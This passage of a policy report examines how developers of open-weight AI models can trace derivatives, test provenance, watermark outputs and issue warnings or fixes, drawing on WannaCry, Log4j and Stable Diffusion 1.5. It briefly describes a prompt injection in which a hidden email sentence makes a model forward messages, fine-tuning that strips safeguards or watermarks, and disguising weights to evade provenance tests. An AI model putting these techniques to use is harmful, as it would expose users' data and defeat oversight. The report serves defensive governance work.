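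On Friday 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that locks a computer's files and displays a demand for payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The best record of why it hit so many comes from England's health service, the NHS, although the attackers did not specifically target it.

NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent out an alert on 17 March, eight weeks before the WannaCry attack, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper in *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (National Audit Office, 2018) found that further alerts followed in April. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption,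 some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 GP practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. A free patch was available, but the organisations hadn't installed it. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them improve.

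The damage on the day was limited mostly by luck. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices. The auditors say that properly managed firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had installed the patch. Afterwards, national bodies wrote to every trust asking its board to make sure the trust had acted on all 39 alerts from March to May.

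Responsibility is harder to assign. An essay in Scientific American, *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger*, blames management at the top of the health service. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the official rating of a trust's leadership, but those ratings cover how a trust is run in general, and a well-run hospital can still neglect its computers. Microsoft had already supplied the fix, and the failure was in installing it, which only the users could do.

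### How well the cases fit AI models

The gun files are the closest comparison to an AI model's capability for misuse, because someone who wants an untraceable pistol would ignore a safer replacement for the file. But a general AI model also has many harmless uses, while a gun file serves one purpose, so lawful users lose more when a model is withdrawn. Printing a gun also takes a machine and some patience, which may have kept the number of printed guns low for years. Only the largest AI models are similarly hard to use, because of the computing power they need.

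The illegal links were a flaw for most holders of LAION-5B. Researchers had no use for abuse images and risked prosecution if they downloaded them, so they had good reason to apply LAION's repair. Someone who wanted such images had reason to keep the old list. Weights are much harder to repair this way. LAION could delete 2,236 entries and leave billions of others unchanged, but a model does not store a dangerous ability as a separate entry that its developer can delete. A weights file also does not depend on links that a third party can disable.

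The face datasets are a third case, because the harm fell on the people in the pictures, and most of the researchers who used the data neither suffered from it nor wanted it. They used the data because it was convenient and nobody stopped them. An employer could likewise keep using an AI model that treats some job applicants unfairly, either because it doesn't notice the fault or because it doesn't care enough to replace the model. Such users might ignore a notice from the developer but respond to someone whose approval they need, as researchers need conferences to accept their papers. Employers would also be harder to count than the researchers, because papers usually name their datasets, while companies often don't disclose which model they run.

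EternalBlue involved both a misuse capability and a flaw. The people who obtained the leaked tool would never have given it up, but Windows users had every reason to fix the hole it exploited. Microsoft's patch protected their computers without changing the tool, and patching is also the most promising defence against a model that can attack browsers. But EternalBlue relied on one known hole, which a single patch could close. A capable model can look for new holes in many programs, so defenders would need to keep installing patches. Much of the NHS had not installed the one critical patch against EternalBlue after eight weeks.

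## Can a developer keep track of modified versions?

A fault in a released model can carry over to its derivatives, so a developer that wants to warn people needs to know which derivatives exist. The developer can find many of those posted on public hubs and can test whether a suspected derivative is related to the original model, but it cannot find private copies or see how people use any copy.

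### What people post publicly

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent in a "base model" field. They also mention the parent in the model card, the page that describes the model, or in the model's name, where an ending such as GGUF or AWQ usually marks a compressed copy. Anyone can collect these pages in bulk. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models, arranged into family trees that each have an original model at the root. Collecting them meant going through many lists, because Hugging Face lists at most 1,000 models at a time.

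*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,142,823 public repositories as of October 2025 and reports 1,033,781 links between a model and a direct parent. The number of derivatives is somewhat lower, because a merged model has two or more parents. Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026).

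Download counts help a developer decide which modified versions to look at first. Forum posts and security researchers' reports can reveal others. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found versions trained for malicious tasks.

### What stays out of sight

When a bank fine-tunes a model on its own computers, no hub has a record of the new version. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the developer also can't trace misuse back to its source.

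Even a public application may not identify the model it contains. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 2,104 links between an application and a model, all involving models that came with a proper copyright notice. The application kept the notice in only 121 cases (5.75%). The auditors had other evidence of which model each application used, but a developer can't count on finding any for a closed commercial product.

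Some model makers don't name the parent model either. For example, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list says in *Output derivatives clause* that the company Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing this.

A model's ancestry is even harder to trace after distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The new model picks up some of the old one's behaviour without containing any of its weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but makers rarely disclosed this kind of influence in a standard way, and popular models were no better documented than the rest. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of Hugging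 Face models have metadata listing their training datasets, which might offer a clue to their ancestry.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report for CAISI also known as NIST AI 800-4, summarises three workshops and 87 papers. It deals only briefly with modified versions, listing the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring. Workshop participants said that many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service. The experts had not settled who should monitor AI systems or who should fix the problems found. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but sets no duties. It doesn't cover the spread of models, so it offers little help to a developer trying to trace derivatives. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also acknowledges that misuse is hard to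 monitor after release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

### How use restrictions get lost

A developer may find a modified version whose users have never seen the original terms. Some developers forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware, but they put these conditions in a licence or model card, so the conditions carry over only if each new uploader copies them. Xu and colleagues measured how often uploaders keep them by tracing the 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions, through up to ten successive modifications such as fine-tunes or merges.

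The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by about 41% at each step (a half-life of 1.31 steps). At that rate, if all the original models showed a restriction, about 59% of their direct derivatives would still show one, followed by 35% of the next generation and 20% of the one after that.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could use public documents to work out which rules applied to each model. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The most common obstacle was missing licence information. They emphasise the seventh step, which they call the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20% there. The 38% figure seems more important, since most derivatives are only a few steps from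 the original.

These figures describe only the public record, and a restriction may still legally bind a user who can't see it. The study also covers only derivatives whose parent models the researchers could identify, and makers who hide a parent model presumably don't pass on its terms.

Records are better for software packages. On PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, each package lists the others it needs in a machine-readable form. Licences there become less restrictive over the first two steps and then roughly level off. The comparison is loose, because a program that needs another package doesn't usually alter it.

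A hub could improve the record for models. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a rule that derivatives inherit their parent's licence had almost no effect when it covered half of the unlabelled models, because many had no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring developers to declare a licence for every model had an effect at lower coverage. When this rule covered three-quarters of the unlabelled models, the horizon moved from step 7 to about step 20 on average, although individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

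### Testing a model for shared ancestry

When an uploader doesn't name a parent model, the developer can test for one. The main methods differ in what they require and where they fail.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Cost | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry inference | Weights of every model in a group | A family tree | Rises with the number of pairs | Merging, distillation, disguised weights |
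| Independence test | Weights of two models | A p-value | Low for each pair | Distillation; cannot tell parent from sibling |
| Output comparison | Answers from the suspect, the original and unrelated models | A p-value | Many queries | Heavy modification |
| Watermark in weights | A secret pattern, and the suspect's weights or answers | Match or no match | Work before release | Distillation, several modifications combined |
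| Watermark in outputs | A secret key and some text | A score for the text | Training before release, for most methods | Fine-tuning, merging, deliberate removal |

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a derivative stays close to its parent. Models trained separately start from different random weights and end up far apart. To infer ancestry, a program can measure the distance between each pair of models, group the close ones into families and look for signs of which model in each family came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports rebuilding a family graph of more than 500 models from their weights alone.

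Comparing 500 models with one another takes up to 124,750 comparisons, and Casper and colleagues estimate that charting a hub like Hugging Face would take millions. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model needs just one comparison per candidate.

Merged models are hard to trace because existing methods mostly assume a single parent. Distilled models are harder still because they contain no copied weights. Someone can also disguise a copy by reordering the units within a layer and rearranging their connections to match. The model gives the same answers as before, but few of its weights match the original's when compared one by one.

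*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests for whether two models had separate origins. If they did, the order of the units in one model is unrelated to the order in the other, so shuffling one model's units shouldn't make the pair look less alike. A program can make 999 shuffled copies of one model and compare each with the other model. If the original pair is more alike than all 999 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning models with separate origins would produce such a result at most 1 time in 1,000.

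Across all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, these tests correctly identified every related pair. They still worked after extensive fine-tuning. Another version first matches units by how they respond to text, so it works even if someone has deliberately disguised a model or changed its architecture. But a positive result shows only that two models share an origin, since one may descend from the other or both may descend from a third.

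If the suspect model runs on a company's servers, the developer can't get its weights and has to compare its answers with the original's. Raw similarity is misleading because even unrelated models often agree. Almost any model will complete "The capital of France is" in the same way. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses unrelated models as controls, and counts the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the original significantly more often than the closest control does. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) takes a different approach, which requires the original's training data, plus either a lot of text from the suspect or a set of newly trained models for comparison. Casper and colleagues think this approach could eventually help to trace models with different architectures, including distilled ones.

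### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that the developer adds before release. A watermark in the weights identifies the model, for example through a faint pattern of noise or an unusual response to a secret prompt. A watermark in the outputs identifies text the model has written, so the developer might recognise the text online without knowing who generated it.

One common output watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into "green" and "red" ones, then makes the model favour green. To check a text, the developer counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

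z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If γ is 0.25, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens. A text with 80 green tokens scores about 4.9, and fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary texts would score that high by chance.

A hosted service can apply this preference in the program that chooses each token, but anyone running open weights could delete that step. Researchers therefore train the model to imitate watermarked text until it favours green tokens without the extra step. GaussMark instead adds secret noise to some of the weights and needs no training. Checking a text for GaussMark's watermark takes more computing than checking for green tokens, because the developer has to run the text through the model.

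An output watermark must also survive the changes people routinely make to open models. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods against compression, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging and fine-tuning. Most watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them.

Scharff and colleagues tried to make the mark survive merging by imitating a merge during training. At each step they mixed the watermarked weights θ with the original weights θ₀:

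merged weights = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

One way to make a watermark easier to detect after merging is to train the model's weights so that they still produce watermarked text when mixed with other weights in randomly varying proportions. With one popular merging method, this improved detection by 25 percentage points on average over ordinary watermark training.

Fine-tuning still made the watermark much harder to detect. Before fine-tuning, the detector caught about 98% of watermarked texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. After fine-tuning on a subject such as mathematics, it caught only about 15–25% of texts on that subject and 28–40% of texts on other subjects. These were ordinary modifications by people who weren't trying to remove the watermark. Tse and colleagues warn that a malicious user could strip such labels by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing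 how it runs.

A developer that released a model without a watermark can't add one to the copies people already have. Few prominent developers seem to have prepared for this. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards of 16 models or model families for mentions of five kinds of safety measure. Ten of the 16 were the most-downloaded 2025 releases from leading organisations, and the other six were image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes.

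| Safety measure | Models whose documents mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 8 of 16 |
| Testing the model after harmful modification | 1 of 16 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 16 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 16 |
| Tracing the model's origin or derivatives | 0 of 16 |

The audit covers only disclosure, and its list of models dates from October 2025, before Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. A developer might also have a reason to keep a watermark secret, but hubs and outside researchers can't check for a watermark they don't know about.

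### A monthly scan

Suppose a model has 1,000 derivatives. One large hub hosts 700 of them, and 600 of those have pages that identify the parent model. Another 100 are on other public sites, and 200 are private. These numbers are invented, but the accuracy of the scan can come from a real program.

Each month the developer searches the hub with a program like the one Xu and colleagues used. They checked theirs against GPT-5's reading of the same model pages. It found 93.8% of the parent links, and 94.2% of the links it reported were correct. With the same accuracy, the developer would get these results:

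| Where the derivatives are | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| On the hub, parent identified | 600 | 563 |
| On the hub, parent not identified | 100 | 0 |
| On other public sites | 100 | 0 |
| Private | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 563 |

The scan finds 94% of the derivatives with an identified parent, 80% of all derivatives on the hub and 56% of derivatives overall. The last figure assumes 200 private derivatives, but nobody knows the real number. If there were 2,000, the figure would be 20%.

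The developer would also get about 35 false matches, since 563 correct results at 94.2% precision imply about 598 results. A false match might occur because a page mentions the model only for comparison in a table of test scores, or because a different model has a similar name. Mistakes are especially common for models with no parent. The program used by Xu and colleagues wrongly assigned a parent to about 31% of these. A famous model would probably get more false matches than an obscure one because more pages mention it.

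Repeating the scan each month would catch new uploads, but it would keep missing the 100 derivatives whose pages don't identify the parent. To find those, the developer could compare the parent's weights with those of every model on the hub that has the same architecture. If there are 20,000 such models, each with 8 billion two-byte weights, the developer would have to download 16 GB per model, or 320 terabytes in total. The hub already has the files, so it could run the comparisons more easily.

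Chance matches would also be a problem. If the developer counted any p-value below 1% as a match, about 199 of the 19,900 unrelated models would match by chance, roughly twice the number of real derivatives. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would cut the expected number to 0.2, but each comparison would need far more shuffled copies.

A stricter threshold wouldn't exclude siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same base model. For example, WizardLM-2 was fine-tuned from Mixtral-8x22B, so a test for its descendants would also match other models fine-tuned from Mixtral-8x22B, even if their makers had never used WizardLM-2.

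### What a developer could reasonably monitor

Developers could reasonably have a duty to search the large hubs for public modified versions of their models. The search uses public information, and research teams have already done it for all of Hugging Face. A company with a widely used model could search every month, while a student who releases a small experimental model might check only after someone reports a problem.

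Testing the derivatives takes more work than finding them, so the developer could test a random sample. If 5% had a serious fault, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty derivative (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The developer should also test the most popular derivatives, because their faults could affect the most people, but it shouldn't treat them as representative of the rest. For example, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined only the 4,023 most downloaded of the 555,755 models then on Hugging Face for security risks, because checking them all would have taken too many resources, and reported a 2% margin of error. That calculation assumes a random sample, and popular models may be safer or riskier than others.

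Comparing weights makes most sense when the developer suspects a particular model, such as one named in an incident report. A single comparison takes little compute, and the developer can investigate a match before accusing anyone.

A duty to monitor all use would be unworkable, because every private copy would have to report back to the developer and users could prevent that. A law that demanded complete monitoring would therefore in practice forbid the release of open weights. Even if monitoring worked, participants in the CAISI workshops worried that it could invade users' privacy, and privacy is one reason organisations choose open weights.

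## How could a warning or a fix reach the people who run the model?

Finding a derivative protects its users only if the developer then warns them and offers a remedy, and they act on it. Hubs and hosting companies can pass a warning to many users, but no such channel exists for private copies. Software makers face a similar problem. In their best-documented case, about half of new downloads were of a repaired version within weeks, but a tenth were still of an unrepaired version after five years.

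### From discovery to action

Suppose many firms use an open-weight model to handle their email. A researcher finds that a sentence hidden in an incoming message makes the model forward other messages to a stranger.

The developer starts by repeating the attack on its own copy of the weights, using several programs for running the model. If the attack works in only one of them, the fault is probably in that program, and its makers should fix it.

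The developer then lists the affected versions by name and file hash, and looks for derivatives that may have inherited the flaw. Hugging Face lets visitors filter its models by family tree, which makes public derivatives easier to list. A compressed copy probably has the flaw because it behaves much like the original. A fine-tuned or merged model may not, so the developer has to test a sample of these. The developer can also publish the test as a harmless version of the attack, so that anyone, including people with private derivatives, can check their own model.

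Companies that run the model for others and makers of popular derivatives can each protect many users, so it makes sense for the developer to give them the details and a repaired version a few days before everyone else. The developer then publishes an advisory explaining which versions have the flaw, what can go wrong, how to check for it and what to do.

The developer can measure uptake by comparing downloads of the old and repaired versions, asking hosting companies whether they have switched, and repeating the test on public derivatives a month later. These methods don't cover private copies.

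A notice from September 2026 has many of these parts. Kemerer (2026) wrote it for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers report software flaws to the companies responsible. It concerns a Hugging Face function that could apparently download files from an untrusted model's page before checking whether the user allowed this. The centre had notified Hugging Face on 4 August, four weeks before publication, but had received no statement. No patch was available, so the notice recommends avoiding the function with untrusted models and checking the folder where it stores files for anything unexpected.

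That flaw was in software for loading models. Public advisories about the weights themselves are hard to find, and security specialists are still debating whether the usual system for cataloguing flaws should cover weights.

### Should model flaws go in the usual database?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each known software flaw its own identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Companies can use scanning tools to check their installed software against the CVE list.

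NVIDIA argues that giving a model a CVE identifier is usually a mistake. CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to NVIDIA, the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the model. In the email example, the application lets the model forward messages without the user's approval, which a better application would require.

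This is good advice for application makers, but if hundreds of applications use a model that is unusually easy to hijack, each maker has to discover the weakness separately. A public entry for the model, with the hashes of affected versions and a test for derivatives, would let them look it up. The entry wouldn't have to be part of the CVE system.

Fixing the surrounding software is still better where possible. TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. People had downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times before a patch came out, although the flaw affected only those who had installed an optional package. Updating the library once protects a user from every malicious model that exploits the flaw.

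### Who misses the warning

| Channel | Who gets the warning | Who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card notice | Visitors to the original model's page | People who already have the file, and users of derivatives |
| Hub banner | The same visitors | The same people, and anyone whose software downloads the model automatically |
| Email to registered downloaders | People who asked the developer for access | People who got the file elsewhere |
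| Hosting companies | The host, which can update the model for its customers | People who run their own copies |
| Makers of derivatives | Makers the developer can identify and contact | Users of private or abandoned derivatives |
| Vulnerability database | Organisations that check it | Organisations that don't know which models they use |

The easiest option is to post a notice on the model card. Chae and colleagues propose strengthening model cards as a source of information for people who build on open weights, and a dated list of known problems would fit well there. But a notice mainly helps new users, because someone who downloaded the file last year has little reason to return to the page.

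On Hugging Face, a developer can add a line to an old model's card that displays a banner linking to the new version. Users can't tell from the link alone that the old version is dangerous, so the developer should add a warning. Hugging Face could also show this warning on the page of every model listed as a derivative of the affected one, since it already has the information to do so.

Emailing people who registered for a model is the closest equivalent to writing to registered car owners. If a developer requires people to request access to a model, Hugging Face lets it download a list of their usernames, full names, email addresses and request dates. This list could be valuable, because direct notice worked much better than press releases in consumer product recalls. But the developer has to set up registration before the release, and some people will prefer a re-uploaded copy that doesn't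 require registration. The person who registered may also have left the company that now relies on the model.

Hosting companies look like the best channel for a fix, since one company's update can protect all its customers without the customers having to do anything. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that companies running models for others can monitor how people use them. The developer still has to find these companies, and some may offer the model under another name, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2.

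Partnership on AI points out that a hub's enforcement through user accounts works better against people who upload files than against those who only download them. A hub could therefore ask the makers of affected derivatives to display the warning, and make a derivative harder to find if its maker refuses or doesn't reply.

### What the developer can publish

The most complete remedy is a corrected set of weights. Users may have to download tens of gigabytes again, and anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the work on the new one. Doing so might accidentally undo the repair. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Makers of derivatives should therefore run the developer's test after fine-tuning, even if they started from the corrected weights.

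A smaller option is an adapter, an add-on file that adjusts the weights. In a common method called LoRA, the software replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables that it multiplies together. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. At that ratio, the repair for a 16 GB model would be a file of roughly 125 MB.

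A user could try the same adapter on a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning changed the weights by D, the combined weights would be W + D + BA. But the developer designed the adapter for W alone, so the user would have to test the combination, because the adapter might not work on the fine-tuned model or might damage what the user had trained the model to do.

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers. Partnership on AI gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download. Because a guard doesn't change the main model's weights, people can use it with any kind of derivative, including distilled models. It needs extra computing power and will sometimes block harmless requests.

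Safer settings are often the quickest remedy. In the email example, firms could stop the model from sending anything without a person's approval while they wait for corrected weights. The developer could also publish a tool that searches a firm's mail logs for signs that someone has already used the attack.

| Published measure | Who has to use it | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights | Whoever runs the model | Keep the old file, or undo the repair by fine-tuning |
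| Adapter | Whoever runs the model | Load the model without it |
| Guard classifier | Whoever runs the model | Switch it off |
| Safer settings | Whoever runs the model | Change them back |
| Detection tool | Whoever runs the model or makes derivatives | Never run it |
| Defensive information | Potential victims | Victims can ignore it, but attackers can't remove the protection |

The person who controls the computer can ignore or remove everything in the table except a victim's own defences, but other users often can't. For example, if a school installs a guard classifier on its server, pupils who use the chatbot can't switch it off. Tse and colleagues add that guards help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

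Corrected weights are a much weaker remedy when the problem is a capability that people can misuse, even setting aside the old copies still in circulation. Developers can try "unlearning", which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if unlearning succeeded, a user could put the missing information in the prompt, and a capable model might be able to use it.

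Potential victims therefore need help that doesn't depend on the person running the model. Partnership on AI separates reckless use, which product-safety rules can address, from deliberate misuse, which may require public-safety measures. If a model can attack browsers, its developer could test it against current browsers and report any vulnerabilities it finds to the browser makers. If a model is good at fraud, the developer could give banks examples of the messages it writes.

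### How many people install a fix?

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The maintainers released a fix within days.

The security company Sonatype has since tracked how many Log4j downloads are of vulnerable versions. Its report *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) covers that year. The other figures come from IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*, and Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026).

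| Period | Vulnerable share of downloads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, December 2021 | More than 99% | Woollacott |
| January 2022 | Nearly half | IT Pro |
| 2022 | 40% | SC Media |
| Late 2024 | 13% | SC Media |
| 2025 | About 13% | Sonatype |
| 2026 | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |
| Latest count in 2026 | 10.3% | Woollacott |

About half of downloads switched to a fixed version within weeks, but progress has been slow since 2024. In the latest count, around 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads were still vulnerable. In 2025 the vulnerable share was 8% in France and Brazil, 9% in the United States, 28% in China and 29% in India.

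These figures count downloads, which are an imperfect measure of how many systems are still at risk. An automated system may download the same old version repeatedly, while a neglected server with the flaw downloads nothing. SC Media describes the 13% as a share of "active Log4j installations", which download data can't establish. Sonatype also sells tools for managing such components, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

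Sonatype says fixes go uninstalled more out of habit than by deliberate choice. Software developers set a version once and leave it, security tools produce long lists of alerts without clear instructions, and managers reward new features over maintenance. Often nobody knows which team should install the fix. An advisory for a model should therefore name a specific replacement and explain what will change for people who install it.

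Log4j is probably a favourable case, because the flaw was severe and famous. JDOM2, a component for handling XML documents, got a security fix in 2021, yet about 58% of its downloads in 2025 were still of the vulnerable version. Fixing version 2.6 of another component, commons-lang, requires moving to a newer series and rewriting a lot of code. In the months after that fix came out in July 2025, 99.88% of downloads were still vulnerable. Replacing a model could be similarly troublesome if the new one answers differently, since a firm would have to recheck all its prompts and procedures.

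Google (2021) found that most affected Java packages didn't list Log4j as one of their own components but received it through another package. Before the end of December 2021, the makers of nearly 5,000 affected packages had fixed them. Google called this a rapid response, but the rest of the dependency chain still had to update.

Derivatives of a model form similar chains. Suppose a fix has to pass from the original developer to a fine-tuned model, then to a compressed copy, and then to an application. If 80% of people at each of the three steps adopt it, it reaches 0.8³, or about 51%, of the applications. The real rates are unknown and could be much lower. An application maker can often install a newer Log4j without waiting for the package in between to update, but users of a derivative model can't replace its parent separately because the derivative's weights incorporate the parent's.

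More people might use a fix if it were the default download. Sonatype advises companies to make the safe version the easiest one to get and to block new downloads of versions with known flaws. A model developer could put the corrected weights at the original web address and move the old ones to a clearly labelled archive. New users would then get the fix without knowing about it, and researchers could still study the old version.

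### When a warning helps the wrong people

A public advisory also informs attackers. Woollacott reports that they began exploiting Log4Shell at scale almost immediately after its disclosure, with attempted attacks peaking at more than 100 a minute by some estimates. Publishing was still worthwhile because the people at risk could install the fix.

An advisory about a misuse capability could show criminals which version to keep, as in the GLM-5.3 example. It could also lead criminals who had never heard of that version to download it. Describing the capability more precisely also makes it easier to use.

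Security researchers' practice of coordinated disclosure is a partial answer, and it includes the private early warning that LAION didn't get. Whoever finds a flaw agrees on a publication date with the company, and both keep the details private until then. A model developer could similarly start by warning people who can protect potential victims, such as browser makers. Later it could publish a notice that describes the type of attack and how to defend against it, but leaves out the prompts or training methods that bring out the ability.

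Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave some defenders a head start at the best time, before outsiders could run the model. After release, anyone with a copy can discover the same ability, and an embargo cannot stop them.

Embargoes also leak. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, reports that details of PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, leaked in October 2026, and PHP's maintainers had to rush out their release. The next month, details leaked of Java4Shell, another flaw found by the same research firm, Calif. The risk grows with the number of people who know. If 100 recipients each independently had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 37%.

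It also isn't always clear whom to warn. Someone who finds a flaw in Firefox can report it to Mozilla, but a model that can find flaws in many programs endangers thousands of software projects, some of which may have only one volunteer maintainer. If the model is good at deceiving ordinary people, the potential victims are the public, and the developer has to publish the warning to reach them.

Leaving out details also makes a warning less useful. A hospital can't check its systems for an attack it knows little about, and small organisations outside the trusted group have to wait longest for help. Attackers may learn the details anyway from the fixes that software makers publish. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox fixes into working attacks.

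Whether to delay a warning should depend on what defenders can do with the extra time. If a browser maker can fix the security holes a model can find within a month, a month of secrecy is probably worth the risk of a leak. If the model's ability is already well known, secrecy mostly keeps honest users uninformed. The developer should also agree on a publication date in advance, since it might otherwise use coordination as an excuse to hide an embarrassing problem.

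## Do safer successors draw users away from older models?

A developer may not need to repair an old model if it can persuade people to stop using it. It could release a better and safer successor and deprecate the old version, announcing that it no longer recommends or maintains that version. If most people then switch because the new model is better, use of the risky one shrinks without a recall. This would protect even people who switch without ever reading a safety notice.

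The image generator Stable Diffusion suggests that safer successors do little to draw away people who want the dangerous ability. A filtered successor came out about a month after version 1.5, but many users disliked it. Version 1.5 still had millions of downloads a month three years later, and as of late 2024 it was the model child abusers used most.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successors

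Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that generate images from written descriptions. The New York company Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022. According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-protection charity Thorn, Runway built on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and the London company Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, the dataset that turned out to contain links to abuse images.

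Thorn considers 1.5 unusually risky, partly because of those images and partly because the training data included both explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, and a model that has learned both concepts can combine them.

Stability AI tried to prevent this in version 2.0, released in November 2022, by filtering adult images out of the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to block either images of children or pornography, because a model that could produce both was too dangerous (Fortune, 2022). The filter scored each image on how likely it was to be unsafe. The model's documentation, hosted by Microsoft, gives a cut-off of 0.1 and calls it conservative. A cut-off that low also excluded many harmless photographs.

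Users complained about version 2.0. Creative Bloq quotes one who said Stability AI had "nerfed", or weakened, the model, and another who thought users should decide for themselves whether to make explicit images. The model was also worse at imitating named artists. According to The Decoder, this was because it processed text in a new way, not because Stability AI had selectively removed those artists' work. Since the safety filter and the new text processing arrived together, the complaints don't show how many people would have accepted the filter alone.

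Stability AI partly relaxed the filter within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the original filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company trained 2.0 further on data from a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but rejected fewer harmless images by mistake. This was sensible because it restored some of what ordinary users had lost without deliberately bringing back explicit material, but people who wanted explicit images still had a reason to stay with 1.5.

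Many users evidently stayed with an older model after safer successors came out. In December 2023, the Stanford report on LAION-5B called an older version of Stable Diffusion "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Fortune (2023) reported that this version was still built into other applications and tools, so some people may have used it without choosing it.

### Runway deletes the page

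Stability AI made the safer successor, but Runway controlled the download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI therefore could not put a deprecation notice on the older model.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by the campaigners who had pressed for the removal, reports that 1.5, the most popular image generator on the site, had been downloaded more than 6 million times in the previous month.

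The model and hundreds of its derivatives remained on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image generators. Civitai told the campaigners it would remove 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse. An account called "SD v1.5 community" had a copy on Hugging Face itself by 7 September, nine days after the removal.

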